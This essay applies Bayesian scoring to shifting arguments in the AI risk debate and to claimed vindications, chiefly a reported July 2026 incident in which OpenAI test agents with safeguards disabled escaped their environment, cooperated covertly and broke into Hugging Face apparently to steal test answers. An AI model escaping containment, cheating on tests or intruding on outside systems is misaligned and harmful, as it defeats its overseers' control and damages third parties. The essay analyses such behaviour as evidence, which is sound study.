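The concerned camp's main argument has changed at least once. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) starts from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which combined the alignment problem with the assumption that AI capabilities would jump abruptly, and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Such a jump would let one AI system get far ahead of all the others and prevent engineers from solving alignment by trial and error. It would also make it plausible that an AI system would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act, because if progress were slower, weaker systems would presumably try the same thing and get caught.

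Adamczewski found that by 2019 prominent writers were dropping parts of this argument. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem but argued that human values could lose their influence gradually. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about, none of which depends on a jump. He noted that proponents had worked out these arguments in less detail, and that the last three rarely involved existential risks.

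*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, lists at least six distinct arguments that attendees at a conference gave for the same conclusion. Ngo wrote that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field's reasons change but its conclusion stays the same.

In the comments on the post, Ngo offered three possible explanations for the shift. New people may have joined because of the old arguments and then replaced those arguments, the original proponents may have changed their minds, or the change may be mostly in emphasis. He counted the first two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A commenter replied that even a sound field would see some of these changes, so only an unusual amount should count as evidence.

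The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observed amount of change is if the worry is sound and if it is unsound. If a field with a sound worry replaces its main argument within ten years with probability 0.6, and a field with an unsound worry does so with probability 0.8 (both numbers are invented), the Bayes factor is 0.75. This is weak evidence against the worry, as Ngo thought, because people also revise their reasons when they are learning. Ngo's example is nuclear weapons, which people in the 1930s could have feared for several quite different reasons and still have been right.

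A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* who had been involved from the early days says that the gradual story wasn't entirely a late addition, since early writers wanted a single controlling AI partly because they thought competition among many AIs might end badly. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people who worried about a jump had always put its probability below 50%. Another suggested that people who mainly feared misuse already existed in 2010, and that the community had since widened to include them. If so, the community's membership changed, but the position's weights may not have.

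These recollections came after the event and don't document any weights. Having once mentioned a story doesn't show how much weight someone gave it. One of the same commenters sketched a future of worsening AI accidents amid bitter political disagreement, ending in catastrophe, and called it "just a thought". This documents the gradual misbehaviour story, but hardly a 50% weight on it.

How much the shift should have lowered the camp's odds depends on the earlier weights. Suppose a decade of gradual progress had a probability of 0.3 if a jump is coming (it could still lie ahead) and 0.9 if progress stays gradual. In 2014 Eve put 0.6 on the jump, 0.3 on the gradual story and 0.1 in reserve, while Frank put 0.9 on the jump and 0.1 in reserve. Eve's version of the concerned camp then has a likelihood between 0.45 and 0.55, and Frank's has at most 0.37. Against a rival camp with a likelihood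 of 0.8, the odds of Eve's version fall by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, and those of Frank's by a factor of at least about 2.2. Frank should also still have at least about 73% of the camp's weight on the jump. If he now says that the gradual story was the main worry all along, he has changed his 2014 weights after the fact.

The record is much better from 2019 onwards. Christiano had published his story, and the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues gave sudden takeover no special place among the routes to catastrophe it named. Its median of 20% for "other scenarios" is an actual reserve, although it is conditional on a catastrophe and larger than the 10% in the examples. The gradual stories should therefore get their full share of credit for anything that happened after that date.

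### From paperclips to trained goals

More recently, views have shifted on where an AI's dangerous goals would come from. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this shift from the concerned camp's perspective. In the old thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the whole world into paperclips. When large language models arrived, critics objected that these systems have no goals. They argued that the models predict the next word, which in practice means imitating people, and that a model imitating a nice assistant will be nice.

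*The Hugging Face Incident* credits *AI 2027* with the reply that the harmlessness of early chatbots was only temporary. On this account, companies wanted agents that could carry out long tasks, so they would add a new kind of training, on coding, hacking and games, that rewards success. This training would teach a system to want to succeed at its current task and to repeat whatever had worked before, and would give it abilities that help with tasks in general.

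Whether this reply counts as a late addition depends on the evidence it is meant to explain. A version published in 2025 is late as an explanation of why chatbots seemed to have no goals, so it can draw only on the weight that concerned people had already given to goals that come from training. Some of that weight was on Christiano's influence-seeking systems of 2019, but his story didn't include a pause in which systems had no goals. The reply was also a forecast of how agents would behave, and it came before the break-ins of 2026, so its supporters can score those events with the weight they gave it in 2025.

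The post also defends the older paperclip thought experiment, remarking that misalignment "was always going to work" like this. That is harder to accept, because the paperclip story didn't address how training produces goals, which was the point in dispute with the critics. It did include the general idea that a system can do what it was told in a way nobody wanted, and it deserves credit for that.

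### From a stall to slow spread

Sceptics now put less weight on the scenario in which AI capabilities stall and more on the one in which AI is capable but slow to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor published the best-known version of the second scenario in 2025.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100 and gave some weight to the possibility that it wouldn't be widely deployed, so they were considering slow deployment before benchmarks surprised them in 2025. Their record on speed is worse, because the superforecasters in their earlier tournament had expected too little progress in AI. Fast progress is therefore evidence against the pace they expected, though it doesn't refute their long-run view.

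Other sceptics did rely on a stall or something close to it, such as those of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Anyone in that group who now says the real obstacle was always adoption needs the same scrutiny as Frank.

Another invented pair, Gina and Hugo, shows why it is so hard to tell from current opinions whether a sub-scenario was added after the event. Gina gave 0.7 of the sceptical camp's weight to a stall, 0.2 to slow spread and 0.1 to the reserve. Hugo gave 0.9 to a stall and 0.1 to the reserve. Benchmarks then improve rapidly, which had a probability of 0.1 under a stall and 0.6 under both slow spread and the concerned camp. The likelihood under Gina's version of the sceptical camp is between 0.19 and 0.29, so the Bayes factor against it is 2.1 to 3.2. Hugo adds slow spread only afterwards. Even if he gives it his whole reserve and treats the progress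 as certain under it, his likelihood is 0.19, so the factor against his version is at least 3.2.

Afterwards both mostly believe in slow spread. Gina gives it 63% of the camp's weight (leaving her reserve aside), and Hugo gives it up to 53%. They would sound much the same in an interview. Only their earlier statements show that Hugo should have moved further towards the concerned camp.

From now on, the slow-spread scenario can gain weight only from slow adoption, about which it makes a definite forecast, not from benchmark progress.

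Both camps made these changes in response to steady, rapid progress, which led one to give less weight to a sudden jump and the other to give less weight to a stall. Each camp's leading sub-scenario now fits that progress, so more of it will do little to show which camp is right.

### How cosmologists score a flexible theory

Cosmic inflation also has many versions. Gubitosi and colleagues use two simple models to show why this flexibility is an advantage. One predicts an exact value for some quantity, and the other allows any value in a range. In one of their illustrations, the exact prediction is 0.5 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose the flexible model allows any value from 0 to 1.

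| Measured value | Distance from the exact prediction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 standard deviations | 20 to 1 for the exact model |
| 0.54 | 2 | 2.7 to 1 for the exact model |
| 0.56 | 3 | 4.5 to 1 for the flexible model |
| 0.60 | 5 | about 13,000 to 1 for the flexible model |

The flexible model can lose by at most 20 to 1, but there is almost no limit to how badly the exact model can lose. Gubitosi and colleagues want to reward theories that risked failure, but the odds in the table already do this. The exact model wins only if the measurement falls in about a tenth of the allowed range, but it can then win by up to 20 to 1. A concerned or sceptical story that names a year and a number runs the same risk for the same kind of gain.

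The number of versions that a measurement rules out is a poor guide to how strongly it counts against the whole theory. If the 85 versions of inflation in the study by Gubitosi and colleagues had equal weight, and a measurement eliminated 60 of them but was equally probable under the other 25 and a rival theory, the odds of inflation against its rival would fall by a factor of 85/25 = 3.4. If the 60 had only 10% of the total weight, the odds would fall by a factor of 1.1. The number of surviving versions is also a poor guide, because a theorist can always add more. Likewise, a long list of refuted or surviving AI scenarios means little without their weights.

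Gubitosi and colleagues think inflation could become easier to test. If evidence from another field, such as particle physics, showed that only one version was viable, inflation would make sharp predictions. Similarly, if researchers learned, for example, how training gives rise to goals, they could discard stories on both AI camps' lists without waiting for an incident.

### Supersymmetry after the collider searches

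Supersymmetry in particle physics is a closer match to a camp whose early hopes failed. It is the hypothesis that every known kind of elementary particle has a partner of a different type. In the low-energy version, the partners are only moderately heavier than the known particles, and from the late 1980s many physicists expected a powerful enough collider to find them. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN has found none.

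Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, ask how much confidence the theory should have lost. The searches exclude partners with masses up to about 3 TeV (a unit of energy also used for mass) if they interact through the strong nuclear force, and up to about 0.5 TeV if they don't. Much of the mass range the theory allows is above those limits. In two attractive versions, the partner that makes up dark matter has a mass of 1.1 or 2.3 TeV, out of the collider's reach. The measured mass of the Higgs boson allows partners as heavy as about 1,000 TeV.

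Dawid and Wells find that the confidence of someone who was optimistic beforehand should fall only moderately and remain substantial, while a pessimist's should hardly change. The confidence of physicists in general fell considerably further than that.

Under Strevens's formula, the dispute is over how much weight supporters of low-energy supersymmetry had placed on versions that the collider couldn't test. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a physicist gave the theory 60% before the collider started, and that the collider would have found any partners within its reach. If the physicist thought the partners were 70% likely to be within reach, given that the theory was true, finding nothing lowers the 60% to 31%. If they thought it was 30% likely, the 60% falls only to 51%. Many supporters had sounded as if they thought it was about 70% likely.

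Dawid and Wells estimated reasonable starting probabilities more than a decade after the collider began operating, so hindsight could have biased their analysis. They guard against this with two general principles. The starting probability of a new theory should reflect how often theories in the field have succeeded, and large differences between starting probabilities need a reason. When no record of earlier weights exists, people in the AI debate can similarly choose weights using a rule they would also apply to the other camp. The principle about past success is harder to apply, because the study of AI risk has few settled predictions.

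After the failed searches, some physicists came to doubt that conceptual arguments can show whether an untested theory will succeed. Strevens's formula leaves out this kind of doubt, since it lets an event affect the core claim only by refuting one combination of claims. The concerned camp's early case relied on conceptual arguments too. If the reasoning that led people to expect a sudden jump was faulty, they should also trust similar reasoning about goals a little less. The same applies to sceptics who argued from first principles that language models would soon stop improving and now argue the same way that people will keep AI under control.

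### Keeping score without likelihoods

Cosmologists can calculate the probabilities in dispute. Theories of consciousness are more like views on AI risk, because many of them give no probabilities. According to Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, when supporters test these theories against each other, they tend to count a successful prediction as support for the whole theory, but a failed one only against some detail, such as how the experimenters measured brain activity. He calls this a "one-way evidential ratchet".

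He proposes that a success should support a theory only as deeply as the matching failure would have counted against it, with both settled before the result is known. His example is a large experiment on two rival theories of consciousness, in which one prediction concerned activity in the back of the brain. The experiment did not test the core of either theory, so a success could have supported only a claim about how the brain implements consciousness.

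A theory's supporters can revise it after a failure. The revised theory is a successor that keeps support only for the parts that stayed the same, and the old failure stays on the record. Chis-Ciure thinks this fills a gap in Lakatos, who judged a series of theories over time but had no rule for what a single success or failure shows when it happens.

The method needs no probabilities, so either AI camp could use it now. Some people claim that training agents for success gives them dangerous goals. If such agents had behaved well for years, these people might have attributed this only to the details of the training and kept their estimate of catastrophe. If so, agents that behave badly support only the claim about training. If they would instead have become less worried about catastrophe, bad behaviour is also some evidence for their wider view. Likewise, a sceptic who counts slow adoption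 as evidence that AI is a normal technology should say whether fast adoption would have made them doubt people's ability to control AI, or only their forecast of how quickly companies buy software.

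## Claims of vindication tested on events of 2025 and 2026

Few people in the AI debate say before an event which view each possible result would support. So after most events, someone in each camp can claim vindication, meaning that the event shows their camp is right and the other is wrong. Two such claims about the same event can't both be correct, but they can look equally convincing.

### Best against worst

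The invented break-out had a probability of 0.8 under the gradual misbehaviour story and 0.05 under the capabilities stall story. A concerned person who compares these two finds the event 16 times as likely under their own camp's story. A sceptic who compares ordinary engineering, at 0.7, with sudden takeover, at 0.2, finds it 3.5 times as likely under theirs. The Bayes factor between the camps was only 1.42, in favour of the concerned camp.

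Each person has compared the best-fitting story in their own camp with the worst-fitting story in the rival camp and ignored the weights on the stories. Correct factors in the two directions always multiply to 1. If the break-out multiplies the odds on the concerned camp by 1.42, it multiplies the odds on the sceptical camp by 1/1.42. The two claimed factors multiply to 56, which is the ratio of the highest to the lowest likelihood inside the concerned camp (0.8/0.2 = 4) times the same ratio inside the sceptical camp (0.7/0.05 = 14). The more the likelihoods vary within a camp, the more room both sides have to claim the event as vindication.

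Choosing which stories to compare lets both camps claim vindication from the same event only when their likelihoods overlap. In the runaway example, the event's probability was between 0.1 and 0.6 under the concerned stories and between 0.01 and 0.05 under the sceptical ones. Even the comparison most favourable to a sceptic, 0.05 against 0.1, counts against the sceptical view. A concerned person can still exaggerate by comparing 0.6 with 0.01 and claiming a factor of 60, when the correct factor is about 14.

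A simple correction is to use the event's probability under the rival's best story. For the break-out, the ratio is then 0.8 to 0.7, or 1.14. This is not the Bayes factor between the camps, because it leaves out the weights, but it quickly shows when a claim depends on comparison with a weak version of the rival view.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

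The invented break-out resembles this incident, so its numbers are useful for checking people's reasoning about the incident. They can't measure how strong the real evidence was, because nobody wrote them down before July 2026.

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the incident a textbook example of misalignment. The agents pursued success at their task in a way their developers didn't intend. This favours the gradual misbehaviour story, but the best rival story, ordinary engineering, also predicts that capable AI will cause accidents that people then contain. Alexander points out that AI systems have cheated on tests for years and have recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. A sceptic who knew both facts also had good reason to expect an incident like this.

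Many people say they expected the Hugging Face hack. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, describes such behaviour as obvious and predicted. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, sees it as a long-expected event. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, notes that Hugging Face's disclosure mentioned a scenario the industry had been forecasting. If informed people with different views of AI risk all expected an incident of this kind, it does little to show which of them is right. It is strong evidence against anyone who thought it very unlikely, and Alexander is right that such people should change their minds. But they should give more weight to every explanation that made it likely, including ordinary engineering.

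The AI safety organisation MIRI suggested that the incident may be an example of instrumental convergence. Zvi only partly agrees. The agents did seek internet access, which helps with almost any goal, but all their actions led directly to the target, and they didn't seek power in general. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that there is no evidence the agents resisted being shut down once discovered. But by Alexander's account, they already had everything they wanted by the time Hugging Face reacted. They were therefore unlikely to resist whether or not instrumental convergence is real, so the lack of resistance is weak evidence against it.

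### What a mild first incident shows

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander attacks what he takes to be the economist Tyler Cowen's argument, that people should worry less because the first real case of the danger was mild. Cowen opens his own post, reproduced in Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026), by remarking that some people are reacting "in very dramatic fashion". Alexander compares the argument to the reasoning of a cancer patient who takes comfort because the first symptom is only a cough.

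On this view, people already know how bad hacking can be and that AI keeps improving, so one mild case adds little. A gap in this argument is that doctors know from seeing many patients that cancer gets worse, while nobody has a comparable record of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether these incidents will get worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first incident is mild with probability 0.90 if later incidents will get much worse, and 0.99 if they will stay mild. A severe first incident would have multiplied the odds that things will get worse by 0.10/0.01 = 10. A mild one multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. By the conservation rule, anyone who would have counted a disaster as strong evidence of danger has to count a mild incident as slight reassurance. So Cowen's argument, as Alexander reports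 it, is right about the direction of the update, and Alexander is right that the update is small.

The reassurance is larger for someone whose main fear was a sudden takeover, because in the example that story gave the break-out a probability of only 0.2. Cowen and Alexander may differ partly because the argument is stronger against some concerned stories than others.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also finds grounds for optimism. The summary line of his article *Hugging Face* is that the takeaways are "more encouraging than people realize". This reading best fits the view of AI risk as ordinary engineering. The event is encouraging compared with sudden takeover, but not compared with gradual misbehaviour, under which a contained intrusion was close to routine.

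### Negligence and normal accidents

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks the word "rogue" is convenient for OpenAI because it absolves the company of responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, also blames the company's sloppiness. He thinks the system did what such test systems are built to do and showed no surprising new ability.

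If ordinary practice would have stopped the agents, that supports the ordinary engineering story. But that story also depends on companies following ordinary practice, and on Khlaaf's account one of the leading companies didn't. Negligence is consistent with the concerned camp's best story. In Christiano's and Kulveit's scenarios, competition pushes people to hand over more to AI than they can oversee. People close to OpenAI told the *Financial Times*, which Zvi quotes, that the race with Anthropic had left the company underprepared.

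Negligence and misalignment are therefore compatible explanations, since OpenAI could have been careless and its models could also have pursued aims it didn't intend. Poor precautions would mostly explain why the agents' attempt to break out succeeded, but not why they tried, which depends on their training.

An OpenAI staff member told a reporter that models had escaped from test environments before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes but couldn't patch everything. This bears on whether better precautions would be enough, because repeated escapes after repeated repairs are unlikely if the cause was a single careless mistake. Khlaaf can answer that the environment was never fully sealed off, since the agents could still connect to an outside service. People can test whether a properly sealed and monitored environment would contain the agents.

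The test was also badly designed. According to an analysis that Alexander quotes, some tasks had several possible solutions, and an agent that chose an unintended one failed. Stealing the answers was therefore a better strategy than solving the tasks honestly. To a sceptic, this is an ordinary design flaw that engineers can fix. Alexander worries that companies' training exercises have the same flaw and so teach systems that cheating works. A flawed test was likely under both accounts, so the flaw doesn't favour either.

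The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that people should expect incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, and even welcome them, because they prompt preparation for worse attacks. It cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in complex technological systems. It also cites the Morris Worm, which a graduate student released in 1988, meaning only to measure the size of the network. The worm disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, and the shock led to the creation of a national computer emergency team.

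This is the ordinary engineering account with a historical precedent. The gradual misbehaviour view also predicts early accidents and hurried repairs, so the precedent matters only if repairs keep up with the danger. The article's history is mixed on that point. The emergency team began with four part-time workers, and building a worldwide network of such teams took until about 2005. According to the article, nobody has that long this time. Perrow raised the inevitability of accidents to suggest that society might redesign or abandon some technologies, so a person can call the intrusion a normal accident and still belong to the concerned camp.

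Noahpinion's *Roundup 87* argues from the same incident that if long-running groups of agents are unstable, companies will need people to keep them on task, so AI will replace fewer workers than many expect. People in either camp could believe this.

### A warning against overclaiming

In remarks that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Buck Shlegeris, who works on the risks of misaligned AI, warned his own side about a claim many people he knew were making, that the incident showed current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied alignment training to some of the models involved, in which case the incident couldn't show that the training fails.

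His point is about a missing fact, and its effect can be calculated. Suppose a model without alignment training breaks out with probability 0.6. A model with the training breaks out with probability 0.5 if the techniques are useless and 0.1 if they work. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Chance that the models had no alignment training | Likelihood if the techniques are useless | Likelihood if they work | Bayes factor for "useless" |
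|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

People who announce the factor of 5 are assuming the top row, in which the models had alignment training. If the models turn out not to have had it, those people will have to withdraw the claim, which is why Shlegeris feared that concerned people would look foolish. Alexander replied that OpenAI had mentioned only removing a filter that blocks risky hacking requests, so the lack of alignment training was a guess. Shlegeris also said that models already on the market cheat in various ways, and that it wouldn't be very surprising if they did something like this. A correct argument can therefore use those models, because their training is not in doubt.

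### How much of the story to count

The likelihoods also depend on how someone describes the event. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack. Platformer then covered a 91-page report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who had studied the incident with OpenAI's permission. Ajeya Cotra, who made the weighted forecast of transformative AI described earlier, responded to these details by saying that the incident was "far more severe than I expected" and felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 471*).

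Cotra's surprise is useful evidence because she is a concerned researcher who says events exceeded her expectations. It conflicts with the claim that the incident was exactly what concerned people had predicted. An intrusion by cheating agents may have been predictable, but agents cooperating on this scale seem to have been much less so, at least for her.

Suppose that, given a break-out, covert cooperation of this kind has a probability of 0.3 under sudden takeover and gradual misbehaviour, and 0.1 under every other story. The likelihood of the fuller description is then 0.146 for the concerned camp and 0.038 for the sceptical camp, so the factor rises from 1.42 to 3.8. The added detail lowers the probability under every story, but proportionally more for the sceptics.

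Reassuring details also change the factor. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has gone rogue, but notes that the agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. If the concerned camp gave that detail a probability of 0.6 and the sceptical camp 0.9, it multiplies the factor by 0.67 and brings it back to 2.6. Counting only the details that favour one camp skews the factor toward that camp, even if every detail is true.

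The wording used to describe an event can also decide the result in advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that secret "AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI and that one of them took over part of the company. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) endorses a complaint by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but objects to the language. Hardly any sceptical story gives much probability to a takeover by a civilisation, so anyone who accepts that description has nearly accepted the conclusion. A calculation needs a description that both camps would accept, such as how many agents cooperated, for how long, and what they did.

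### Who changed their mind

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *It's worse*, says he had been on the optimistic side of the debate. He had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down, and he accepted that this obliged him to change his view when the evidence came. After reading the METR and Redwood analysis, he wrote that the moment had arrived, much faster than he had imagined. This is a real move between camps, and he made it under a rule he had published beforehand. The rule would have been stronger if it had specified what evidence would count.

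Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author, didn't change his view. When Mounk asks him about the incident in the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan still ranks extinction from AI alongside the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. He isn't necessarily being stubborn. Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so he presumably puts little weight on a stall. A sceptic who put all their weight on ordinary engineering gave the break-out a probability of 0.7, against 0.54 for the example's concerned camp, and the ratio of 0.77 should make that sceptic slightly less worried. Kaplan does need to defend the comparison with aliens, which sets his starting odds.

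The AI critic Gary Marcus's reaction in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* does not fit neatly into either camp. He stresses that OpenAI had disabled guardrails and that the system followed instructions without setting high-level goals of its own, but he also calls the hack a wake-up call and wants a slowdown or a pause. In *Going rogue*, Olle Haggstrom calls the hack the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. That is mainly a claim about capability, so it counts heavily against a stall in AI progress, but not against sceptics who already expected AI to become very capable.

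Tomas Pueyo (2026) writes in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that the hack happened as people who fear AI had predicted, so their other predictions, such as AI that replicates itself and tries to neutralise humans, are now more likely. That inference holds only in comparison with views that didn't expect the escape. Ordinary engineering did expect it, so compared with that view, the escape is little evidence that the later predictions will come true.

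Pueyo's own probability of catastrophe nonetheless "probably" fell over the same week or so, because people were finally reacting. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to Alexander, the letter also raised the estimate of humanity's chance of survival held by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project by a single-digit number of percentage points.

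Someone can consistently conclude that the concerned camp gained credibility and that the risk fell. Pueyo and Kokotajlo think people are now more likely to act, which lowers the chance of catastrophe under several stories. Their risk estimates should fall only to the extent that the reaction surprised them. If they had thought it 80% likely that a first serious incident would provoke a response of this size, their earlier estimates should already have included most of the reassurance.

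The readings disagree less about July 2026 than about what happens next:

| Reading | Story it favours | Best rival story | Later evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook misalignment | Gradual misbehaviour | Ordinary engineering | Whether agents trained in better-designed tasks still cheat |
| A mild first incident | Ordinary engineering | Gradual misbehaviour | Whether the harm grows as agents become more capable |
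| Negligence | Ordinary engineering | Gradual misbehaviour | Whether sealed and monitored tests hold |
| Normal accident | Ordinary engineering | Gradual misbehaviour | Whether response teams improve as fast as the agents |
| Confirmed fears, lower risk | Gradual misbehaviour | Ordinary engineering | Whether companies and governments do slow down |

### The reception of GPT-5

The opposite claim to the Hugging Face ones came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind, whereas the leading models were bunching at similar levels.

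Sacks compared the release with the concerned camp's worst-fitting story. If a disappointing flagship model had a probability of 0.25 under sudden takeover, 0.8 under a stall, and 0.5 under every other story, comparing the stall with sudden takeover would give a factor of 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 in the sceptics' favour. With the weights from the break-out example, the camp likelihoods are 0.425 for the concerned camp and 0.62 for the sceptical camp, so the correct factor is 1.46. The sceptics still gain about as much as the concerned camp gains from a single break-out.

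Even this factor may be too high. In *AI 2027*, the best-known story of a rapid take-off, AI starts to speed up AI research substantially only in early 2026, some months after GPT-5's release, so a weak product in 2025 was not very unlikely under that story. If the probability of a weak product given a rapid take-off is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the factor falls to 1.24.

The reply to Sacks was that GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a leap but hadn't fallen below the existing trend. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI had also released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen part of the improvement.

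The same release also showed on-trend progress. Suppose that such progress had a probability of 0.4 under a stall, 0.6 under sudden takeover, and 0.7 under the other stories. Alone, it favours the concerned camp by a factor of 1.16. If the two facts about the release are independent within each story, together they favour the sceptics by a factor of 1.17. Either camp could therefore claim the release as vindication by citing only the fact that favours it.

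Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make this claim, since they don't count a disappointing release as support for their thesis. In the terms of the example, the disappointment was about as likely under their view as under most of the concerned stories.

People who treated the release as a sign of a stall did worse. A sceptic who counted only the disappointment would have raised the stall's share of their camp's weight from 40% to 52%. Eleven months later, agents using a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one broke into Hugging Face. With the likelihoods from the break-out, this lowers the stall's share to 8%. Because both camps had moved some weight after GPT-5, the break-out would also multiply the odds on the concerned camp by 1.9 instead of 1.42. The two events together leave the concerned camp ahead by a factor of 1.3, which is less than either side claimed for the event it liked.

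### The mathematics olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had disagreed for years about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps. In February 2022, Christiano published their forecasts on a related question in a forum post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They estimated the probability that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal at this contest for secondary-school students, working within its time limits. Christiano's estimate was less than 8%, and Yudkowsky's was more than 16%.

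Yudkowsky's 16% was his probability that an AI would be able to win gold, whether or not it met the original challenge's requirement that its developers release it publicly before the contest. He thought that requirement could block a success even if the ability existed. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's answers.

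Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it at most 8%. The Bayes factor in favour of Yudkowsky's view is 2 at those limits and higher at their true probabilities. A factor of 2 should move someone who gave the two views equal credence to 67% on Yudkowsky's. Christiano had said that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, which is also a factor of 2. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84 = 1.10 in Christiano's favour. The success was stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than a failure would have been for Christiano's, because both thought success unlikely.

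"Yudkowsky predicted it" is therefore too strong, since the probability he gave it may have been as low as one in six. The result surprised both men, but it surprised Yudkowsky less, so the odds shift in his favor.

Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his mind. He thought it might raise his probability of a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid rise to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. With an 8% chance of a medal, the conservation rule implies that his probability should have fallen to about 28% without one. Few people in the debate have published enough for such a check.

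The outcome less clearly supports Yudkowsky's view that progress comes in sudden jumps. A Google DeepMind system had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold that year, so the gold in 2025 looks more like steady progress that went faster than Christiano expected. The bet measured speed, which both men had taken as a sign of how sudden progress would be. Someone who sees speed and suddenness as separate questions should give Yudkowsky more credit for his forecast of speed than for his view about jumps.

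Christiano separately forecast a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and his rule for identifying that problem usually picked the sixth. Neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that outcome, so the result provides no Bayes factor.

The bet is also weak evidence about the two camps. Both men are concerned about AI, so its result mainly shifts weight among the concerned stories. The sceptical group in the 2023 collaboration came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 2.3%. Yudkowsky's forecast does better than theirs by a factor of at least 7, but that factor applies to forecasts of mathematical ability, and a sceptic can expect very capable AI to be safe.

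### A test for vindication claims

Someone who claims that an event vindicates their camp should be able to show four things:

- **A record.** The camp's predictions and the weights on its sub-scenarios were public before the event. A story that someone added or promoted later gets only the weight that the camp had reserved for it.
- **The rival's whole mixture.** The comparison uses the rival camp's average likelihood, and the best-fitting rival story is in the average with its full weight.
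- **A Bayes factor.** The claim gives a number, or at least a range, for a description of the event that both camps accept.
- **The opposite result.** The person says how far their odds would have moved the other way if the event hadn't happened.

The olympiad forecasts come closest. They were published three years in advance, addressed the same question, and imply a Bayes factor for each outcome. They don't include weights on separate stories, but each man's overall probability is enough to compare the two views.

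No claim about the Hugging Face incident holds up as well. In 2025, *AI 2027* argued that training agents for success would give them dangerous goals, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can control AI without solving alignment, but neither gave a probability for an incident of this kind. The closest recorded forecasts are the answers to the 2023 METR question, to which the concerned group gave 25% and the sceptics 1%, but the intrusion didn't show all the abilities that the question requires.

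Even without records from before July 2026, the camps can prepare for the next event. Khlaaf's argument suggests a good one to use, which is that within two years, agents under test escape from an environment that an independent auditor has certified as sealed and continuously monitored, and break into an outside company. As an illustration, this event could have a probability of 0.5 under gradual misbehaviour, 0.2 under the other two concerned stories, 0.1 under ordinary engineering and 0.01 under the other two sceptical stories. With the weights that the example's camps held after the first break-out, its probability is 0.42 for the concerned camp and 0.09 for the sceptical camp, so it would favour the concerned camp by a factor of about 4.5. If the two years pass without such a break-in, and auditors have certified enough tests to make the trial fair, the factor is 0.64, and a concerned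 person who had accepted these numbers would have to lower their odds by about a third.
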